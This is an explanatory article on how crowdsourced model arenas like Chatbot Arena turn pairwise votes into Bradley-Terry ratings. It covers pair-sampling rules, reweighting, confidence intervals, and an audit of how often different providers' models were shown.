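# How pairing, exposure and model retirement shape ratings in crowdsourced model arenas

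## How an arena turns votes into ratings

A crowdsourced model arena is a website that ranks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by its visitors' preferences. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operator uses the votes to compute a numerical rating for each model and publishes the ratings in a league table. The best-known such site is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. On November 22, 2026, its table for text conversation covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

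Visitors supply the prompts and votes. The operator decides which models to pair, how often to show each one, which unreleased models to include and when to retire old models. These decisions affect how precise a rating is and, under some conditions, what it measures.

### From research project to company

LMSYS, a research collective that grew out of the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in spring 2023. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked the first models on about a week of votes and put its own chatbot, Vicuna-13B, first. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, according to the operators' main technical paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). In September 2024 the project moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, and became known as LMArena. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gives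 independence as one reason for the move. The project incorporated in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). In January 2026 it dropped the "LM" from its name. The company now sells evaluations to model developers and other customers, and HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts its October 2026 valuation at $3.1 billion. It ranks models for text, images, video, web search and other uses, and Arena (2026) claims more than 82 million votes across all of them.

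### A battle, from prompt to vote

A battle is one anonymous comparison of two models on a user's prompt, ending in a vote. The site offers no preset prompts, so visitors write their own. Both answers appear side by side. A visitor who can't decide at first can keep chatting with both models until they prefer one, or can press "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over grades because thousands of strangers will not apply one grading scale consistently, but each can say which of two answers they prefer.

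The models' names appear only after the vote. The software then draws a new pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, and neither do votes from the mode in which visitors pick the models themselves. The operators also filter out conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker, because the name can reveal which model wrote a reply. Some of the models are private variants, which are unreleased and compete under code names, and the public may never see their scores.

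The operator collects a long list of pairs and outcomes. Summarizing these as each model's share of wins would ignore the strength of its opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site led by researchers at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. The comparison would be fair only if every model played every other. A chess player who wins three quarters of her games at the local club is not necessarily better than a grandmaster who wins half of his against other grandmasters.

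### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength and derives every win probability from the difference of two strengths. Write ξ (the Greek letter xi) for strength. The natural logarithm of the odds that A beats B is then just the gap between them:

$$\log\frac{P(A\ \text{beats}\ B)}{P(B\ \text{beats}\ A)} = \xi_A - \xi_B$$

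Only gaps appear in the formula, so adding the same constant to every strength changes nothing, and the operator has to fix the zero point by convention. Arena reports the strengths on the scale familiar from chess, where the same relation reads

$$P(A\ \text{beats}\ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

with R for the rating. One unit of ξ equals 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7 rating points. (Arena describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which is right for strengths in base-10 logarithms; natural-log strengths need the factor 173.7. Either way the step is cosmetic.) A lead of 100 points predicts winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. In the November 2026 table the first model stood at 1,527 and the second at 1,520. Seven points correspond to a win probability of 51%.

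To put numbers on the chess example, suppose model X meets only opponents 200 points below it, while model Y meets only its equals and is 100 points stronger than X. X wins 76% of its battles and Y wins 50%, so a table of raw win rates would put X far ahead, even though Y would beat X in 64% of direct meetings. The Bradley-Terry fit avoids this mistake by finding the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate). In the unweighted fit, each model's predicted number of wins, added up over the opponents it actually met, equals the number it won. X's 76% win rate therefore places it only 200 points above its weak opponents.

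The formula has no separate outcome for a tie, so the arena's operators count one as half a win and half a loss, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023). The "win probability" is therefore strictly an expected score. A model that wins 50% of its battles, ties 28% and loses 22% scores 64%, the same as a model that wins 64% and never ties. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), lists alternatives, such as the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, that give ties their own probability. The half-and-half rule is simpler, but it treats every tie as a sign that two models are close in strength, and models of very different strength may well tie on a question that is trivial for both.

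For its first months, the arena used online Elo, the chess rating method, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game in proportion to how surprising the result was. Later games count more than earlier ones, which suits chess players, who improve or decline, better than language models with fixed weights. LMSYS found that the ratings were unstable. As a temporary fix, it calculated ratings for 1,000 random orderings of the votes and averaged them. In December 2023 it switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the full vote history at once, so the order of the votes no longer mattered. This method assumes that models don't change. LMSYS conceded that companies can change a hosted model without notice, and it began to list dated versions of such models separately.

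Each published rating comes with a confidence interval, and these intervals determine the published ranks. Under the rule LMArena adopted, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper ends exceed its lower end. In one of Arena's 2026 tables, a Google model rated 1,526 ± 7 has a rank spread of 1 to 2, and an Anthropic model rated 1,516 ± 7 has a spread of 1 to 4. The site used to print only the best possible rank, which favored models with few votes because fewer intervals lie wholly above a wide one.

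### How precise a rating is

The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of votes. A simple example, ignoring ties, is a model that has n battles against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known.

Each battle is then a coin toss. The share of wins has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, a small change in the win share moves the log-odds four times as far, because the slope of the log-odds at probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when p is one half. The standard error of the strength is therefore 2/√n, which is the same as 1/√(n/4), and in rating points

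$$\text{standard error} = \frac{173.7}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

With 3,000 votes, n/4 is 750 and its square root is about 27.4, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, to each side. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many votes.

Published margins follow the formula fairly closely, at least for new models. In Arena's tables, a model with 2,927 votes has a margin of ±12, where the formula gives 12.6, and a model with 605 votes has ±25, where it gives 27.7. The published margins are probably a little narrower because of ties, since half-points vary less than wins and losses. For models with many votes, the formula gives margins that are too narrow. A model with 83,454 votes has a margin of ±3, where the formula gives 2.4, and one with 71,020 votes has ±4, where it gives 2.6. The opponents' ratings are themselves estimates,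 and many opponents are not evenly matched, so more votes for one model cannot remove all the uncertainty.

Votes between unevenly matched models add less precision to the ratings because their results are more predictable. The information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of the models wins, so it is greatest when p is one half.

| Rating gap between the two models | Stronger model's win probability | Votes needed to match 1,000 votes between equals |
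|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 64% | 1,085 |
| 200 | 76% | 1,370 |
| 400 | 91% | 3,025 |

The loss is small up to a gap of about 100 points and grows steeply after that. Small leads take many votes to confirm, however well the operator pairs the models. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, each model would need roughly 19,000 votes to confirm a seven-point lead.

### What pairing can change

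Battles link models in a network called the comparison graph. These links let the fit compare models that never battled each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 100 points above B and 200 above C, and the fit predicts that A would beat C in 76% of battles, even with no votes on that pair. The models can share a common scale only if a chain of links connects every pair.

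Much of the table depends on such inference. The 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, so even nine million votes would average only about a hundred per pair, and the operator does not spread them evenly. The pair-sampling distribution gives the probability that the platform draws each possible pair. With three models, for example, A and B might meet in 50% of battles, A and C in 30%, and B and C in 20%. A model's sampling rate is the share of battles in which it takes part, so A's is 50% + 30% = 80%. Some pairs can have probability zero. For example, Arena (2026), in its policy of April 30, requires at least one publicly available model in every battle, so two private variants never meet.

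Arena ratings use votes to estimate a target ranking, which is defined by a stated mix of prompts, voters and pairs. One example would be the order of the 427 models on the prompts that visitors typed in November 2026, with every pair counting equally. A table for programmers' prompts alone would have a different target and might well have a different leader. Chiang and colleagues weight every pair equally by default. Because some pairs are drawn more often than others, they correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, which gives a vote more weight when its pair was less likely to be drawn.

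If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, the definition of a rating would not need to include the mix of pairs. Every pair would reflect the same strengths, and any connected pattern of battles would lead to the same ratings with enough votes. Pairing would affect only precision. A model with more battles would have a narrower interval, and votes on lopsided matches would add little information.

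The Bradley-Terry model is misspecified when real win probabilities do not follow it. The textbook example, which Fang and colleagues also use, is rock-paper-scissors. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so no set of strengths can describe all three results. Fang and colleagues explain that the win probabilities of n competitors can vary in n(n − 1)/2 independent ways, one for each pair, while the model has only n − 1 numbers to describe them. For Arena's text table, that means 426 numbers for 90,951 pairs. The fitted ratings are therefore the best compromise across the pairs that have votes, and pairs with more votes count for more.

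Changing which models are paired can change their ratings substantially, even when voters' preferences stay the same. Suppose A beats B in 70% of battles, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If all three pairs meet equally often, all three models get the same rating by symmetry. If the operator never pairs C with A, the fit puts A 147 points above B and B 147 points above C, so A ranks first, 294 points above C. These ratings predict that A would beat C in about 84% of battles, when A would actually lose 70% of them.

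More votes narrow the interval around A's rating but do not remove the effect of pairing on the rating itself. Chiang and colleagues use a "sandwich" interval, which remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but it covers the best-fitting strength for a given mix of pairs and votes. A narrow interval on the leaderboard is therefore good evidence that chance error is small, but it does not show whether a different schedule of battles would have produced a different order.

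Real models are surely less cyclical than rock, paper and scissors, so how much this matters in practice has to be tested. LMSYS faced the question early. OpenAI replaced the March version of GPT-4 with a June version on June 27, 2023, and the arena retired the old one. When LMSYS later rated the two separately, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS suggested that users might really have preferred the old version, that the visitors and their prompts might have changed after July, or that the comparison might have been unfair because the old version had never been compared with models that joined after it left. LMSYS could not tell which was right from the votes it already had, so it returned the March version to the arena, partly against its successor, and after about 1,000 new votes its results were holding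 up. By the formula above, 1,000 votes give a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so a 49-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size remains uncertain.

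## Chatbot Arena's published rule for choosing pairs

In January 2024 Chatbot Arena had 50 models, which form 1,225 pairs, and visitors were casting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. An even spread would have given each pair about one vote a day. Chiang and colleagues write that they instead concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar performance, where the winner was less certain, and that this gave stable results with fewer votes. They give no formula for this early weighting. Their reasoning agrees with the table of vote values in the previous section.

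GenAI Arena, a site that ranks image and video generators, started in February 2024 with a simpler design. Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024) explain in *GenAI Arena* that its software picks two models at random. They acknowledge that some models can end up with far more matches than others, and they planned to switch to a method that favors models with few matches. In the site's October 2024 table, one image generator has a margin of +17/−19 points and another has +45/−42. Random draws give models that are on the site at the same time similar numbers of matches, so the difference probably arose because models joined at different times.

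### The formula

Chiang and colleagues also published a rule that takes account of the votes already cast. Before each battle, the software calculates how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval around each pair's win rate. It then draws a pair at random, with probabilities proportional to those gains. With n for the number of votes a pair already has, their equation 9 reads

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_{t,a,a}}{n_t(a)}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_{t,a,a}}{n_t(a)+1}}$$

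Here a is a pair of models, t numbers the battles, and P is the probability that the software draws pair a for battle t. Σ̂ (sigma with a hat) is the estimated variance of a vote on that pair, a measure of how much the results scatter. The left-hand root is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the right-hand root is what it would become after one more vote if the variance estimate stayed the same. ∝ means "in proportion to". The software computes the difference between the roots for every pair and divides each difference by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

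Suppose the models in each of two pairs are evenly matched, so that a single vote has a variance of 0.25. One pair has 100 votes and the other has 1,000. One more vote would cut the first pair's standard error by 0.025 percentage points, from 5 to 4.975, but the second pair's by only 0.0008. The rule therefore draws the first pair about 31 times as often. In general, one more vote reduces the standard error by about σ/(2n^1.5), where σ is the standard deviation of a vote and n is the number of votes the pair already has, so ten times as many votes make the reduction about 31.6 times smaller.

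A pair's vote count affects its chance of being drawn much more than the closeness of the match does. A vote has a standard deviation of 0.5 in an even match and 0.3 in a match that one side wins 90% of the time, so with equal vote counts the rule draws the even pair 1.67 times as often. This advantage shrinks as the even pair gets ahead in votes, and in the long run the even pair has only about 23% more votes than the lopsided one. The rule therefore spreads votes almost evenly over pairs, whereas the earlier practice concentrated them on pairs of similar models.

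The rule also strongly favors new models. Suppose each of the 1,225 pairs has 200 votes, which was about the average in January 2024, and a 51st model has 10 votes against each of the others. If all variance estimates are equal, the new model takes part in 77% of all battles. Once it has 50 votes against each opponent, its share falls to about 24%.

### Dividing by the draw probability

Uneven draws would distort a simple pooling of the votes, so Chiang and colleagues correct for them. Their first target is the win matrix, a table of the true win probability for every pair. They estimate each entry θ (theta) with equation 4:

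$$\hat{\theta}_T(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{H_t\,\mathbb{1}\{A_t = a\}}{P_t(a)}$$

T is the total number of battles across all pairs. H is 1 if the voter prefers the second model of the pair and 0 if the voter prefers the first. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if battle t was between the models of pair a and 0 otherwise. Suppose the site has held 10,000 battles and drawn one pair with probability 0.01 each time. That pair has had 100 battles, and its second model has won 70. Each win counts as 1/0.01 = 100, so the wins add up to 7,000, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated win rate of 0.70.

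The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments. In any one battle, the pair comes up with probability P and then contributes θ/P on average, so its expected contribution is θ whatever the value of P. The estimate stays unbiased even if the software changes the probabilities in response to earlier votes, as long as it records the probability used for each draw.

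The correction adds noise. If the pair had by chance fought 110 battles and the second model had won 77 of them, the estimate would be 0.77, while the plain win share would still be 0.70.

For valid confidence intervals, Chiang and colleagues also require that each pair's probability of being drawn stay above a fixed positive minimum and that these probabilities settle down over time. Equation 9 does not guarantee the minimum. If the first model in a pair has won every battle so far, the estimated variance is zero and the rule never draws that pair again. The equation also divides by zero for a pair with no votes. An arena that used the formula would therefore need a starting phase and a minimum probability. A simulation in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) has both, for a different adaptive policy. It compares every pair at least 10 times before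 adapting, and then still picks a pair uniformly at random in 10% of battles.

Read literally, the paper defines Σ̂ as the variance of the terms in equation 4 after the division by P, so it is larger for pairs that the software rarely draws. In the example above, if the 100-vote pair had always had a tenth of the other pair's draw probability, the rule would favor it by a factor of nearly 100 instead of 31. The variance also depends on which model the operators list second. For a rarely drawn pair, it is about nine times as large when the second model wins 90% of battles as when it wins 10%, although the two cases differ only in the order of the models. The usual variance, p(1 − p), would avoid both effects.

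For the ratings, Chiang and colleagues apply the same division to the Bradley-Terry fit. Equation 7 chooses the strengths ξ that minimize a weighted sum over all votes:

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{P(A_t)}\;\ell\big(H_t,\; p_{\xi}(A_t)\big)$$

Here p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the second model wins, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p if the second model won and −log(1 − p) if it lost. The loss is large when the result was unlikely given the models' strengths. Without the factor 1/P, this is the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit.

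The factor gives every pair the same total weight. In T battles, pair a collects about T × P(a) votes, each with weight 1/P(a), so its total weight is about T. The fit therefore estimates the strengths that best summarize the whole win matrix, with all pairs weighted equally. Two operators with the same models and voters would be estimating the same ratings even if they scheduled battles differently. If they chose different lists of models, they would get different ratings, because the list determines the pairs.

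In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, C usually beats A. Suppose the operator pairs C with A in only 2% of battles and divides the rest equally between the other two pairs. The ordinary fit puts A about 260 points above C. The weighted fit gives all three models the same rating, because a vote between C and A counts 24.5 times as much as a vote on either of the other pairs.

Those large weights make the ratings noisier. Out of 10,000 battles, the 200 votes between C and A carry as much weight as 4,900 votes between A and B, so a few unusual voters can move all three ratings. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, the weights would widen the intervals without correcting anything. They also can't help with a pair the operator never draws, because there are no votes to weight.

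### The test against random pairing

Chiang and colleagues tested equation 9 in a simulation. They fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to 213,576 past votes, treated those strengths as true and used them to generate artificial votes. They then compared how quickly the intervals narrowed under adaptive and random pairing.

| Target | Votes with random pairing | Votes with adaptive pairing | Extra votes with random pairing |
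|---|---|---|---|
| Win matrix, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 54% |
| Bradley-Terry scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The adaptive rule did better at every sample size plotted, but it helped much more with the win matrix than with the scores, which determine the leaderboard. It saved 2,400 of 6,800 votes for the win matrix and 800 of 17,200 for the scores. The 800 votes were less than a day's votes at the time. The gain for scores was probably smaller because a score pools all of a model's battles, so a shortage of votes on one pair matters little if the model has plenty of votes against others.

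Both precision targets are coarse. The target of 0.3 in strength is about 52 rating points, and 0.2 in the win matrix is 20 percentage points. If the simulation included all 50 or so models then on the site, 4,400 votes would average fewer than four per pair, far too few to estimate each pair's win rate that closely from that pair's votes alone. The comparison between the two methods is therefore more informative than the absolute vote counts.

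The artificial votes were also built to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the rule saves some votes, but it could not have detected a change in the ratings. Real votes can deviate from Bradley-Terry, particularly in battles between near-copies of one model. In a simulation based on the arena's 2024 votes, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that a new version's predicted win rate over its predecessor is still off by about 2.5 percentage points after 3,000 votes if all of them come from battles with unrelated models.

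### What the rule leaves out

Equation 9 narrows the intervals around pairs' win rates, but a leaderboard publishes ratings. A rule designed for ratings would consider how much a vote on one pair adds to the information from votes on other pairs. If models A and B have each faced the same 40 opponents thousands of times, their ratings can be estimated accurately without a direct battle. The published rule would still sample A against B often, because the pair has few or no direct votes.

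The formula also has no term for rank. The difference between the 40th and 41st models counts as much as the difference between the first and second, although far more people care about the top of the table. With 50 models, the top ten form 45 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so if battles were spread almost evenly across pairs, only about 4% would be between two top-ten models.

An operator that relies on volunteers also has to keep them interested. If all 427 models in Arena's November 2026 text table were still taking part in battles, choosing all pairs equally often would show a visitor one of the top ten in fewer than one battle in twenty. The newcomer effect could be just as unpopular, since most visitors would meet the same new model for a while, whether it was good or bad. In its later policies, Arena mentions user experience as a reason for adjusting how pairs are chosen.

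### Which pairing rule the site used

Chiang and colleagues call equation 9 "our sampling rule" and describe it in the past tense, but they report results for it only from the simulation. Singh and colleagues write that the method "appears not to be respected or implemented in practice" and recommend returning to it. They point to large differences in how often each provider's models appeared, with models from OpenAI or Google accounting for up to 34% of a day's battles.

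A high peak is weak evidence by itself, because equation 9 could briefly give a newcomer more than twice that share, whoever made it, as the example of the 51st model shows. Persistent differences between models of similar age and vote count would be much harder to reconcile with the rule.

The operators' own policies are clearer evidence. Singh and colleagues report that the operators committed in December 2024 to a consistent sampling rate across models. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated September 8, a model's chance of appearing instead rose with its score and the width of its interval. By April 30, 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described the probability for public models as "typically uniform", with increases for new or leading ones. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version that also covers the site's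 agent mode, keeps the uniform default and refers more generally to adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

All of these policies set probabilities for individual models, whereas equation 9 sets them for pairs. Like equation 9, the 2025 policy gives more votes to models with uncertain ratings, but it also favors models with high scores, which equation 9 does not. The site may have used equation 9 for some time in 2024, but none of the later policies describes it.

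### Whether the leaderboard reweights votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the impression given by the 2024 paper that the leaderboard used the weighted fit in equation 7 from then on. Its account is based partly on a public notebook in which the operators showed how to calculate the ratings.

They call the Bradley-Terry fit "unweighted" if it leaves out ties and "weighted" if it counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win plus one loss. These labels are easy to misread because neither refers to draw probabilities. Both formulas lack the factor 1/P, so the calculation they attribute to Chatbot Arena lets frequently drawn pairs count for more. This is good evidence about the public notebook and somewhat weaker evidence about the live site, which may have run different code.

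LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced on July 23, 2025 that the leaderboard now uses "an improved reweighting scheme", which weights battles in inverse proportion to how frequently they appear. LMArena also reports that reweighting made the intervals wider and would produce more ties in the ranking. This suggests that the previous fit used weaker weights or none, though the word "improved" might imply that some earlier scheme existed.

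The same changelog entry also contradicts the 2024 paper on how the site calculated its intervals. Chiang and colleagues wrote that they had chosen to deploy sandwich intervals, but according to the entry, the site used bootstrapping until July 2025, refitting the ratings to many random resamples of the votes. The paper is therefore not a reliable guide to how the live leaderboard worked in 2024 and early 2025.

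Since July 2025 the operators have consistently said that they reweight. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces an open-source ranking package, lists reweighting among the package's features and describes the package as the code behind every leaderboard on the site. The package replaced older public code that LMArena had stopped maintaining. Its short example doesn't set a weighting option, so the example alone doesn't show whether the package reweights by default. Arena's 2026 policy repeats that the ratings use reweighting.

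The published descriptions still differ from equation 7, the 2024 formula, which divides by the probability the software assigned to drawing a pair. The changelog refers instead to how often battles actually appeared. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same substitution in its analysis of about 89,000 public Arena votes, dividing by each pair's observed share of the data. Every pair then gets the same total weight, which removes the noise from chance variation in how often pairs are drawn. However, each vote in a pair with five votes counts 100 times as much as a vote in a pair with 500.

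It is also unclear from the changelog whether "frequently" refers to pairs or to individual models. LMArena introduces the change by asking what happens when some models appear more than others, and the package announcement refers to models with fewer battles. Weighting by pair would be consistent with the target in the 2024 paper. Weighting by model would reduce the influence of heavily shown models but could still leave some of their pairings counting for more than others.

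Arena claims in its policy that, because of reweighting, the scores "remain unbiased" no matter how it sets the sampling probabilities. This is too strong, because it cannot hold for pairs with zero probability, such as two private variants or two models that were never on the site at the same time. If every pair has a reasonable chance of appearing, the claim is roughly right for large samples, provided that the target is an equal mix of all pairs and that voters and prompts stay the same.

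Recent work supports weighting for that target. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* compares methods under several pairing policies. When pairing is uneven, unweighted nominal 90% intervals contain the true score difference less than 90% of the time, while coverage for weighted intervals stays close to 90%. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks coding systems by the browser games they build, also weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its matchup would be drawn.

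## How often each provider's models were shown

Weighting can stop frequently drawn pairs from dominating the ratings, but it can't add votes for models that were rarely shown. Exposure is the number of battles a model or provider has had, and most of the public figures on it come from the 2025 audit by Singh and colleagues. The audit covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025 and uses records of about 2 million battles.

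Eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere and another works at the Allen Institute for AI (Allen AI), a non-profit lab. Both organizations have models on the leaderboard. The authors disclose that the study grew out of Cohere's experience in 2024, when its model Aya Expanse seemed to appear much less often than its rivals. They asked the operators about it that November. They therefore had an interest in finding unequal treatment, but they published the counts behind their sampling rates, so readers can check how well the data support their claims.

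### The highest daily rates

Singh and colleagues estimated sampling rates from 5,864 battles that their script collected on the live site between January and March 2025, at about 150 a day. In each battle, the script first sent both models a question about their identity, and the answers often revealed which provider had made a private variant. The operators filter out conversations with such questions, so the audit did not affect the ratings. The script then sent a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie.

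For each provider, the audit reports the highest sampling rate that any of its models reached on any day with at least 100 recorded battles. The last column below adds a 95% interval for each rate, calculated from the counts.

| Provider | Model | Battles recorded that day | Highest rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% | 27–42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% | 25–44% |
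| xAI | anonymous-test (private) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% | 15–31% |
| Meta | gaia (private) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% | 13–25% |
| Allen AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% | 2–7% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% | 1–8% |

The gap between the top and bottom providers is much too large to be chance, though its exact size is uncertain. Using each provider's highest day also favors days when one of its models was shown unusually often by chance. Google had 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of such a day.

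Every battle involves two models, so the sampling rates of all models add up to 200%. If 60 models were live on a typical day, an even split would give each 3.3%. Reka's peak may therefore have been close to an even share, while Google's and OpenAI's peaks were about ten times as high.

Much of the variation was between models from the same company. The peaks of individual Google models ranged from 4.5% to 34.2%, and those of OpenAI models from 4.4% to 34.0%. Cohere's private variants peaked at 7% to 11%, compared with about 4% for its public Aya Expanse models. New models seem to have been shown more often. GPT-4.5 peaked on February 28, 2025, one day after the date in its name, and the 2024 sampling rule would also have favored new models.

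Newness does not fully explain the differences in how often models were shown. On March 19, 2025, Meta's gaia appeared in 27 of the script's 151 battles, while Allen AI's OLMo 2 32B, whose name dates it to March 2025, appeared in only five. That was OLMo's highest rate on any day with enough data. A gap this large between two new models on the same day is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect a policy of favoring models the operators expected to do well.

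### Shares of all the data

A peak may last only a day, so total battle counts measure exposure better. Singh and colleagues used counts from the leaderboard's published snapshots to estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. They kept both figures in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but no longer named the companies there.

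The audit also groups models by license. Proprietary models are available only through a company's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, though its license may restrict its use. Fully open-source models have permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Subtracting the audit's counts of open-weight and fully open-source models from the total leaves 119 proprietary models.

| License | Models | Share of data | Average share per model |
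|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source one. These gaps are much smaller than the tenfold gap in peak rates. Retirement accounts for some of the difference in data, since the operators stopped showing a larger share of the open models than of the proprietary ones.

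OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs such as Allen AI and Stanford. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so large companies gained from heavy exposure of both open-weight and proprietary models. The snapshots list only public models, so the estimates probably miss much of the traffic that went to private variants.

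### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the first version of the audit, which put the share of open models at 8.8%. It correctly points out that this figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Google's Gemma, and it gives an official figure of 40.9%. In the later version of the audit, the open-weight and fully open-source shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

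The company introduction *hello from lmarena* instead gives the share of battles that include an open model, which is over 40%. Each battle has two places, so open models could have filled as few as 20% of the places if they never met each other.

LMArena did not dispute that some providers' models appeared more often. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. This is a plausible reason for a site that depends on volunteers. There is also a statistical case for the policy, because it takes many votes to confirm the small rating gaps between the top models.

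Singh and colleagues describe the December 2024 policy somewhat inconsistently. Their main text treats it as a promise of consistent sampling rates, but in an appendix they cite the same policy for giving new models higher weights, and add that models in the top ten also received higher weights. If the appendix is right, much of the unevenness was stated policy, and the remaining complaint is about the policy's effects and how openly the operators applied it.

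### How much precision the extra votes buy

By the square-root rule from the first section, a model with ten times as many votes as another has an interval about 3.2 times narrower.

Suppose a site collects 10,000 votes a day. A model with a 34% sampling rate gets 3,400 votes on its first day, and by the formula in the first section its margin of error is about ±12 points. A model with a 3.3% rate gets 330 votes, and its margin is about ±37 points. The intervals of two models stop overlapping when their ratings are about 23 points apart if both have the higher rate, and about 75 points apart if both have the lower rate.

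The model shown less often catches up if it stays on the site. After ten days at 3.3%, it has 3,300 votes and almost the same precision that the other model had after one day. Being shown often for a short period mainly gets a model a usable rating sooner. Arena currently requires at least 1,000 votes for a listing, which the model shown more often could reach in about seven hours and the other in about three days. Precision remains unequal when exposure stays unequal. By the audit's averages, a fully open-source model's interval would be about 1.5 times as wide as a proprietary model's, if other things were equal.

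Extra votes also narrow a model's rating interval less when the model already has many. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 votes cuts the margin of error from about ±22 to ±15, but adding another 1,000 votes to 20,000 cuts it only from ±4.8 to ±4.7. An operator who wanted the narrowest intervals across the whole table would therefore move votes from heavily shown models to rarely shown ones.

### Why unequal exposure alone causes no bias

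As the first section explained, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, exposure affects only the precision of ratings. A model that is truly 100 points stronger than another should win about 64% of their battles whether they meet 100 times or 1,000. An operator can therefore show one model ten times as often as another without favoring either on average. Where Bradley-Terry fails, as it does for near-copies of one model, the reweighting from the previous section can correct for uneven exposure if every pair has votes.

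Singh and colleagues list "unbiased sampling" among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. This requires the votes on each pair to fairly represent how the two models compare, but it does not require the arena to show every model equally often. Showing a model mainly to visitors who ask the kind of question it handles best would violate the assumption. The audit has no experiment that isolates the effect of sampling rates on ratings. Its evidence of distorted ratings comes from its work on private testing, training data and retirement.

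A rule that shows high-scoring models more often can still bias ratings, because later votes mostly correct a lucky start but an unlucky model gets fewer of them. Suppose a model is exactly as strong as its opponents, and after 100 votes its win rate is equally likely to be 55% or 45%. If it is 55%, the operator collects another 900 votes, which average 50% and bring the overall win rate to 50.5%. If it is 45%, the operator stops showing the model, and its win rate stays at 45%. The average of the two outcomes is 47.75%, which puts the rating about 16 points too low.

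This example is extreme, since a real site does not stop so abruptly. The policy LMArena published in September 2025 also made a model more likely to appear when its rating was uncertain. That would give an unlucky newcomer more votes and so reduce the bias.

### Prompts as a source of training data

Exposure also gives providers data. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the arena sends each visitor's prompt through the developer's API (the interface other software uses to reach the model), so the developer sees every prompt the model answers. By Singh and colleagues' count, about 3 million votes meant about 6 million requests to models, because both models in a battle receive the same prompt. OpenAI's 20.4% share would be about 1.2 million requests.

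Developers whose models run on someone else's servers do not automatically receive these prompts. At the time of the audit, they could use publicly released data or ask the operators for 20% of the data on their own models. Cohere asked and received 43,729 battles from a period of about a year. These records included the votes, which developers cannot see from API requests alone.

A provider with more models on the site also receives more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Private variants add to a provider's share as much as public models do.

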